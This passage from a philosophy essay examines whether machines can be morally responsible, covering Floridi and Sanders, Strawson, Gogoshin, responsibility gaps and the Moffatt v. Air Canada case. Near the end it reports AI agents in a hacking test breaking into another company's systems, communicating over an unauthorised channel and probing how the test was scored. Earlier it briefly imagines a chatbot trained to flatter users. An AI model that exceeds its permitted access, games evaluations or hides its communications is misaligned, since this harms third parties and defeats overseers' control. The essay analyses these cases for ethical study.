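Some people think the critic's fault is moral as well as intellectual. Gordon points out that dominant groups have repeatedly denied full moral status to other people, including African Americans, Jews, Sinti and Roma, and women, and he warns against doing the same to autonomous machines. He expects robot owners to say they can do what they like with what they have made or bought, and he answers that parents make their children but don't own them.

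This history shows that people can be badly wrong about who counts morally, especially when they profit from the mistake. A company that sells the labour of intelligent robots would have an interest in denying that the robots were moral agents. But the history doesn't show that the critic is wrong about machines. People have also made the opposite mistake, by believing that storms and rivers meant to harm them.

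Sparrow addresses this worry because his own view seems to raise it. He thinks we understand what it means to call something a person partly through our responses to one another, such as grief for the dead and remorse for what we have done. We also need to tell serious claims from jokes and figures of speech, and we rely on cues like tone of voice and facial expression to do so. He asks whether people who say they care about a robot would bury it and mark its grave, or need their friends to comfort them after they had "killed" it. If not, they may be saying something they can't seriously mean.

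A reader may ask whether our failure to respond to machines in these ways shows only our own bigotry, as a racist's coldness does. Sparrow replies that his claim is about whether we could make sense of recognising a machine as a person, given the concepts we have. He never said that a machine's standing depends on whether people actually recognise it, and they might not respond to machines as they should. He admits that there might then be machines whose moral standing we could never recognise. He doesn't settle whether that would be a fault in his argument, but he finds it no less believable than the idea that we can reach reliable conclusions with concepts cut off from the judgements that give them their meaning.

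This partly answers the charge. Racists have had all the usual grounds for recognising their victims as people. Slave owners talked to the people they enslaved, gave them orders, punished them for disobedience and feared their revenge, all of which makes sense only if those people had minds. With machines, the dispute is about whether such grounds exist. Someone who examines a machine carefully and concludes that it can't respond to moral reasons isn't behaving like a racist, even if the conclusion is mistaken. It would be much closer to racism to agree that a machine could do everything responsibility requires and still refuse to treat it as responsible because it was made of silicon.

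But what people can seriously mean isn't a very safe guide either. Many slave owners claimed that enslaved parents didn't grieve for their children as white parents did, and some may have been unable to take the opposite view seriously. Sparrow could reply that they were using the concept of grief badly, and that they could have corrected themselves by the tears and faces in front of them. A machine with no face would give us much less evidence to correct such a mistake, so we have reason to look for other signs, and his account doesn't offer many.

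### Denials about today's machines and about all machines

Not everyone accused of short-sightedness has said that machines can never be responsible. Gordon attributes to Johnson and Axinn (not Deborah Johnson) the view that robots cannot in principle be moral agents because they lack free will. They wrote that autonomous robots only mimic ethics. But he reports in a footnote that they were speaking only of present-day robots and thought it conceivable that robots would become full moral agents one day. If so, they can accept most of what he says about the future.

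Gordon also agrees with them about the present. He rejects John Sullins's claim that even today's modest robots are moral agents from some points of view, and he says that nothing like Data exists yet. His paper is from 2018, and systems have changed a great deal since then. But the complaint that the distinction is short-sighted implies that earlier machines fell short, and it doesn't by itself show that any current system is a moral agent.

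Other critics do mean "never". Gordon's example is Bringsjord, who holds that robots will never have an autonomous free will. Baker and Searle also gave arguments meant to apply however clever a machine or program became. Faster progress refutes only critics who infer "never" from "not yet", so anyone who wants to reject these arguments has to find a mistake in them.

The complaint that machines are judged by a human standard is the stronger objection to the claim that no machine can be morally responsible. If a critic's only ground is that machines are unlike us, the claim fails, because many differences don't matter for blame. The argument from other minds is weaker, since it concerns how we find out about minds and not what responsibility requires. But it does show that a critic can't rule out machine minds merely because nobody can observe one.

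None of these complaints refutes a well-supported denial about a particular existing machine. A critic can still say that the bank's points system can't recognise unfairness, or that a certain chatbot's moral verdicts change with the wording, and neither claim depends on how human minds work. But the critic has to check again when the machine changes. Someone who excused a chatbot because it forgot its promises overnight would have to reconsider once its developers gave it a memory.

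## Holding machines responsible without settling whether they have minds

Some writers think people can treat a machine as a moral agent, give it responsibilities or even blame it without first deciding whether it is intelligent or only acts intelligently. If they are right, the gap premise could be true and make no practical difference. But several of these writers mean less by "responsible" than the nurse's brother does when he blames the loan program.

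### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They start from how we describe things. Someone buying a used car looks at its price, its age and the number of previous owners, while a mechanic looks at the engine and the brakes. Each observes some features and ignores the rest. Floridi and Sanders call this choice a level of abstraction, which they define as a finite set of observables, each representing a feature of the thing and having a definite range of possible values.

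On their view, a thing is an agent only at some level of abstraction. If we observed only whether a thing affects its surroundings, an earthquake would be an agent. They want a level at which people are agents but earthquakes are not, so they add the three criteria that Tollon later adapted: interactivity, autonomy (changing state without a direct outside cause) and adaptability (changing the rules by which it changes state, so that the agent appears to learn).

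Their example of a learning machine is Menace, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator takes out a bead for each move it made, which makes those moves less likely in later games. The operator adds beads for the moves it made after a draw, and more after a win, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

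A spectator at a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable. Someone who follows a long series of games sees it improve, and at that level it is an agent. But anyone who can look inside the boxes sees that the procedure for adding and removing beads never changes, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable.

Floridi and Sanders accept all of these verdicts. They think some levels are better than others, and they consider a level that hides the code suitable for software whose users never see the code. Oddly, this means a company could stop its program from being an agent, as far as its customers were concerned, by publishing the code. And if scientists could observe everything in a human brain and found that it followed fixed rules, people would fail the adaptability test too. We would presumably still call them agents, which suggests that the test doesn't capture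 what we mean by the word.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital that record how patients are doing, use this information to make decisions, and revise their methods when a treatment fails. One kills a patient and the other cures one. An observer who records only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability can't tell which agent is the human and which is the machine, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

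They then define good and evil agents by a threshold. People choose a tolerance T and a function f that turns the values of the observables at a given time, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, into a single number. The agent is morally good if f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ T at all times, and morally evil if any of its actions takes f above T. For an email filter, f might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, a filter that missorted 15 messages in 1,000 would be good and one that missorted 30 would be evil. For the loan program, f might be the difference in refusal rates between applicants who have the same finances but live in different neighbourhoods.

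A limit like this could be useful to a regulator, but it is less clear that it measures morality. Floridi and Sanders also apply their definition to a program that plays noughts and crosses, which they count as unethical if it keeps losing after enough practice, because customers might stop buying it. Most people would just call it a bad product. The people who choose the function and the tolerance have to supply the reason that unfair lending is a moral matter and losing at noughts and crosses is not.

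#### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders avoid the question of blame by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. (Shoemaker used the word differently, for cases in which others can demand regard from someone and resent its absence.) Responsibility also requires the right intentional states, and makes praise or blame appropriate. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is accountable for something good, even though the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus is accountable for his father's death, although he did his best to avoid killing him. Floridi and Sanders think moral assessment isn't always about what someone deserves.

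The people in charge of an accountable machine can still monitor and modify it, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without a backup. A critic might object that these consequences only correct the machine, because blame needs somebody who understands it. Floridi and Sanders would agree, since they compare correcting a machine to raising a river's banks after a flood, which nobody thinks of as punishing the river. So although they call machines moral agents, they don't dispute the conclusion that machines can't be morally responsible.

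Their account is more vulnerable to the worry that it shields the makers. They point out that large teams write software, often using components from elsewhere, and that other people change it later, so it may be impossible to find a person accountable for what it does. They suggest dealing directly with the artificial agent instead of looking for its creator, which could help a company avoid blame for a faulty product.

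*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. It argues that if an agent rewrites its own program, its designer is still responsible for what it does, however autonomous it becomes. The idea of levels supports this rather well, because a program may look like an independent agent to a customer who can't see how it works, but its designer can see much more, or could have arranged to, and can't use the customer's ignorance as an excuse.

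### Responsibility as a job in a network

Another way to avoid the question about minds is to ask what assigning responsibility achieves. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson (2008), in *Sharing moral responsibility with robots*, regard responsibility as a social mechanism for regulating behaviour. They think we have reason to call a system responsible for a task if it carries out the task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions. If the task has moral consequences, they say, this could count as moral responsibility. On this view, responsible agency comes in degrees and belongs to a network of people and machines.

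Suppose a hospital has a robot that delivers medicines and has the task of checking that the name on each package matches the name on the patient's wristband. Its designers, its manufacturer, the technicians who maintain it and the nurses who work with it also have tasks. Now suppose the robot gives a patient somebody else's pills. The designers learn that it can't read a creased wristband, the technicians start testing it on creased ones, and the nurses learn to check any delivery where the robot's reading is uncertain. The robot's software also changes so that it stops when it can't read a name. Assigning responsibility has served its purpose if the mistake doesn't happen again.

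In a later paper, *Robots*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Baran Çürüklü say the robot has "functional responsibility". They define artificial morality as a machine's ability to behave in ways that people traditionally think require human morality, which makes it the moral counterpart of acting intelligently. They don't claim that artificial intelligence is the same phenomenon as human intelligence, or that artificial morality is the same as human morality.

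Critics say that blaming a machine is pointless because blame means nothing to it. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü reply that punishment isn't a goal in itself, and that reprogramming a robot solves the problem if it makes the system safe. They add that engineers might one day give robots synthetic emotions that prevent them from repeating a mistake, much as regret does in people. Their model is the "high reliability organization", such as an airline, a hospital or a nuclear power station, which does dangerous work with few accidents. When something goes wrong, people in these organizations ask what failed before they ask who failed, and treat errors as a chance to learn.

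These organisations have good safety practices, but their reasons for withholding blame don't apply to robots. A nurse who expects to lose her job over a mistake may hide it, and then nobody learns from it. A robot that isn't afraid of anything has no such motive. The organisations also make an exception for outrageous behaviour, so a nurse who swapped the pills on purpose would still be blamed. Their practice of blaming people less often therefore doesn't show that blame and correction are the same thing.

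The argument also moves too quickly from having a morally important task to being morally responsible. A smoke alarm has such a task, because people may die if it fails, but nobody thinks an alarm that stays silent is guilty of anything. Dodig-Crnkovic could answer that an alarm doesn't learn or make decisions. These abilities give us more ways to correct a machine and more reason to trust it with a complicated job. But unless they also allow the machine to understand why the job matters, it has only what Hart called role-responsibility, which the friend who told the brother not to blame the program never denied.

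Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take seriously the danger of shielding makers from responsibility. They insist that a robot's functional responsibility does not reduce its engineers' responsibility, and they quote a draft rule by a group of computing specialists under Keith Miller, under which the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson likewise say that producers must make sure a system works properly in circumstances they could reasonably foresee, and that further safeguards should limit the damage when something unexpected happens.

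Even so, a manager who had skipped the wristband tests to save money might be very comfortable in a network where people only ask what went wrong. The network can't regulate her unless somebody is willing to blame her, and she can understand why she is being blamed.

### Blame as something people do

P. F. Strawson argued that we should look closely at blame before asking what would justify it. In his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he observed that when someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he meant it contemptuously. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference others show us, and we have them because we expect a certain amount of goodwill from one another.

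Some pleas show that a person did not lack goodwill. If a woman treads on your hand because she didn't see it, you have nothing to resent, but you still expect her to look where she is going. Other pleas change what you can expect of the person. If a two-year-old treads on your hand, you move it and perhaps teach him to be careful, without wondering whether he despises you. Strawson said we take an objective attitude to someone when we think about how to manage, train or cure them instead of reacting to them as we do to each other.

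Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether anyone could be responsible if earlier causes determine everything we do. Strawson thought we could not give up the reactive attitudes in general even if someone proved determinism, and that the practice as a whole needed no outside justification. His lecture was about people, and the friend could use it against the brother, since engineers seem to take a permanently objective attitude to the loan program. But the lecture has also encouraged philosophers to explain being responsible in terms of how we hold one another responsible, and some of them think we could hold machines responsible too.

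#### Tigard on partial responsibility

Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) draws on contemporary accounts of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. He uses Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) explains that, under this division, an artificial agent that met the requirement for only one of these could be responsible in that respect but not in the others.

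Tigard is also interested in sanctions and in systems that learn from people's reactions. If users press a button to complain about a chatbot's rude answers, training can make such answers less common. He concedes in a note that his general mechanisms for holding things responsible differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another. In another note, he says that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are.

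Pressing the button looks like a clear case of Strawson's objective attitude. The user is training the chatbot, and the training works the same whether or not the chatbot sees anything wrong with being rude. Gogoshin takes from Coleen Macnamara the view that blame is a form of communication. On this view, the person blamed must be able to respond by feeling guilty and making amends. A chatbot can type an apology, but unless it understands what it did, the complaint has changed its behaviour without communicating blame to anyone.

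Tigard could fairly answer that attributability doesn't require this, since you can call a man a snob behind his back. But we would need to know that a chatbot's faults belong to its own character. Suppose a developer finds that customers come back more often when its chatbot flatters them, and so trains it to flatter everyone. We learn a good deal about the developer from this flattery, and if we treat it as the chatbot's vice, we blame the developer too little.

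#### Gogoshin on reliable behaviour

Gogoshin also starts from Strawson but reaches a bolder conclusion, that a robot could be a morally responsible agent if it could reliably behave as moral rules require, whatever went on inside it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be a morally responsible agent is to be a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame.
2. Those practices respond to behaviour and shape behaviour, because we can't observe other people's reasons.
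3. So what they require of an agent is the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms.
4. Some robots could have this capacity.
5. So some robots could be morally responsible agents.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend resents it. Gogoshin argues that the man probably already knew the promise mattered, and that the resentment isn't what made breaking it wrong. The resentment adds a sting, and he may keep his next promise to avoid another one rather than because promises matter. In this way, Gogoshin says, people program one another to follow rules. We also tend to assume that people who behave well have good reasons, and seldom ask whether somebody who gave up his seat was trying to impress the other passengers.

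Gogoshin is right that blame often works like this, particularly on children. But the second premise is too strong. Although we rarely investigate the motives behind good behaviour, we ask about them all the time when someone has behaved badly, which is when we decide whether to blame him. If the man turned out to have missed the move because his mother had collapsed, his friend would stop resenting him. Gogoshin replies that people often invent their reasons afterwards, and that we mostly ask to decide on a punishment. But unreliable evidence about motives is still evidence, and the friend changes his mind about whether to resent him at all, not just about how much to punish him.

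The account has another strange consequence. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity to follow them reliably, and so aren't morally responsible, even though people treat them as if they were. This would excuse a man who cheats everyone he meets, while making a robot that never does wrong fully responsible. A defender of the account could reply that the cheat could behave well if he cared to, but then responsibility would depend on something other than how reliably he behaves.

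Gogoshin discusses the objection that blaming a robot would create a "blame vacuum", the gap left when whoever is blamed can't feel guilty or accept forgiveness. The robot might then become a scapegoat for the people behind it. Gogoshin answers that an agent can be responsible even if it would never be appropriate to blame it actively. We already live with people who can't give us the apology we want because of addiction, mental disorder or terrible circumstances. Society could make other arrangements for those cases, which might compensate the victim and help the wrongdoer do better, and the same arrangements could cover robots.

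These arrangements seem good, and they would help the nurse somewhat. But we need them because the response we seek when we blame someone is missing. Gogoshin admits that the blame vacuum is likely to cause serious problems unless society has first weighed the risks and benefits and agreed on what robots should do. A reliable robot may deserve our trust, as a reliable bridge does, without sharing the blame when it fails.

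#### How far to include machines

According to Gogoshin, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe find the debate about artificial moral agency conceptually confused, with one side looking for inner features such as consciousness and the other looking for functions that a machine could perform. They see no way to reconcile the two sides, so they propose that we stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask which machines, if any, should become part of our social practices, and to what extent.

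This allows us to give different answers for different practices without first settling on a theory of machine minds. A hospital might require its delivery robot to record the grounds for each decision so that someone can question them. It could withdraw the robot from the children's ward after a mistake, as it might withdraw a trainee. Demanding an apology from the robot would be pointless if the patient wanted to be understood, and letting the robot take the blame in the hospital's annual report would be worse.

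But we have to consider minds again when we ask what is good about a practice. An apology is valuable to a patient largely because someone has grasped what happened to her. If robots could do that, we would have a reason to include them in the practice of apologising that we would otherwise lack. Behdadi and Munthe's question is a sensible one for a hospital or a parliament to take up, but answering it partly depends on whether machines have minds.

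### Who answers for the harm

If a machine can't be responsible for a harm, perhaps nobody can. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that as computer technologies become more complex and people become less able to directly control them or intervene, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for them.

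Suppose a company's delivery robots learn their own routes. One learns a route that saves four minutes by crossing a playground, and it hits a child there. The engineers never programmed that route, the company didn't know about it, and the parents can't sensibly blame the robot. Since people are usually to blame only for what they could control and had some reason to expect, it may seem that nobody is to blame. Matthias thought such cases threatened the moral framework of society and the legal idea of liability. Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

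In a doctoral thesis about unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter argues that we can often trace responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate the task. This reply fits the playground case well, because the company chose to let a heavy machine find its own way through streets where children live. Although the company didn't foresee that the robot would cross this playground, it could have foreseen that the machine might choose a dangerous route, and it could have marked some places as forbidden. Similarly, someone who lets an unpredictable dog off the lead can't escape blame by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Deborah Johnson made much the same point about programs that learn.

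A different difficulty arises when many people are involved. If forty engineers, two suppliers and a city council each made a small mistake, it may be hard to say how much blame each deserves. This is a reason to keep good records and to decide in advance who must answer for what. It doesn't show that nobody is to blame, just as it wouldn't if forty people had neglected a bridge.

Delegation can't close every gap, however. Suppose the company tested its robots for a year, kept them away from playgrounds and had someone watching, but a robot still hurt a child through a combination of events that nobody could have expected. No human would be to blame, but there might be no responsibility gap either. If a tree falls on a walker the day after a competent inspection, we call it an accident. A gap exists only if somebody seems to deserve blame, so this case differs from the tree only if the robot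 did wrong and didn't merely cause harm. Semler's imagined program, which knows that unfairness is wrong but has a poor grasp of why, might leave a real gap. To tell a gap from an accident, then, we may have to settle something about the machine's mind.

#### What is lost if nobody is to blame

How much the gap between acting intelligently and being intelligent matters depends on what blame is for. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys the main answers, which give very different results when we apply them to a machine.

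If the purpose of blame is to improve behaviour, engineers can often achieve that by retraining the machine. If the purpose is to make a wrongdoer feel remorse, as Miranda Fricker holds, blaming a machine that understands nothing cannot work. Angela Smith thinks blame is a form of protest, which may be addressed to the rest of the moral community as well as to the wrongdoer. The brother's anger could succeed as a protest, since other people might hear it and agree that the refusal was unfair. T. M. Scanlon thinks blaming someone means changing your attitudes towards them because they have damaged your relationship. The nurse might well change her attitude to the bank, but she had no relationship with its program to damage.

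Some people also want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. Danaher argues that machines will create a "retribution gap", in which the public wants to punish someone but finds no suitable target. He thinks this could weaken trust in the law. Gogoshin thinks we should resist the urge to retaliate, and cites Peter Königs's reply that sanctions aimed at preventing future harm can satisfy the public's desire for justice.

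In this later paper Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame in the traditional sense and accepts that responsibility gaps exist, but denies that they make things significantly worse. Gogoshin argues that we shouldn't be so fond of blame, because it does a good deal of harm and it's doubtful that even humans ultimately deserve it. This won't reassure people who think that a careless executive does deserve blame. Still, both sides can share the goal Gogoshin identifies, which is for someone to prevent the next accident and look after the victims of this one.

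### What courts, lawmakers and the public have done

Courts can make a company pay without deciding whether its machine has a mind. In 1983, a jury awarded $10 million for the death of a man killed by a robot, according to a newspaper report cited by Tigard. Language models have made it easier for a company to suggest that its machine acted on its own, and a tribunal in British Columbia considered such an argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

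Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline didn't allow applications after the journey, as stated on another page of its website, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

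The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It didn't address what chatbots understand, and it didn't have to, because the company had put the chatbot on its website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Even if the chatbot had understood bereavement perfectly, Air Canada would still have been answerable for what the chatbot told customers, as it would be for what a clerk at the airport told them.

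California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Courts could therefore still face Matthias's worry when they decide what a careful developer should have expected.

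Members of the public seem less willing to exempt machines from blame. In the studies of mock jurors and others described earlier, people often blamed AI systems. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found that participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them and didn't think the punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved. Participants were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which the agents would need to pay a fine.

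These answers may make more sense than they seem to, because people who say they want to punish a robot may be protesting at what happened or demanding that somebody do something about it. If so, fining the robot wouldn't give them what they want, but investigating its manufacturer might. The study is poor evidence that machines are fitting targets of punishment, since the participants themselves doubted that punishing them would achieve its purpose. It does suggest that if a company encouraged people to be angry with its machine, they might readily do so.

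### When OpenAI's agents broke into other systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents had communicated with one another through an unauthorised channel and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. After concluding that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, OpenAI contained them and published a technical report. It later paused some of its training. In September, after further incidents, it said it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

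By saying this, OpenAI accepted that it had the job of preventing another incident. This is role-responsibility, and a company can accept it without admitting blame for the last incident.

Floridi and Sanders would probably count the agents as moral agents, at least for an observer who watched them adapt but couldn't see how they worked. The agents were the source of something bad, so on this view they were accountable for it, and it was right to contain them and modify or delete them. Nobody would have to decide whether they knew they were doing wrong. But an investigator who stopped there would not have addressed the people who set up the test.

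Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü would mainly ask why the barriers around the test failed, who was watching, and how the agents themselves could learn to stay within their limits. The engineers would keep all of their own responsibility. This approach gives the most useful advice about what to do next, but it would be less useful for deciding whether anybody owed Hugging Face an apology.

On Strawson's account, that depends on whether anyone showed a lack of regard. If OpenAI took risks with other people's systems that it wouldn't have taken with its own, the staff of Hugging Face could reasonably resent it. They would probably take an objective attitude to the agents, as OpenAI did when it contained them. Tigard might add that the agents could still be responsible in some limited way, for example if the attack reflected their own judgement about how to reach a goal. Surprisingly, the agents don't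 yet qualify as responsible under Gogoshin's test, because agents that break into other companies' computers haven't shown that they can reliably follow moral rules. The account includes robots only while they behave well. Behdadi and Munthe would ask which tasks such agents should have at all, and what people should be able to demand from those who run them.

It is hard to see a responsibility gap in this case. The agents' exact route may have surprised everyone, but a company that tests whether its agents can break into computers has good reason to expect that they might break into the wrong ones. How much blame the company deserves depends on how reasonable its precautions were. On Porter's view, the people who decided to give the agents that task would be responsible.

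Hugging Face could therefore ask OpenAI for an explanation, compensation and better safeguards without knowing anything about the agents' minds. If it wanted the agents themselves to be sorry, it would first need to know whether they could understand what they had done.
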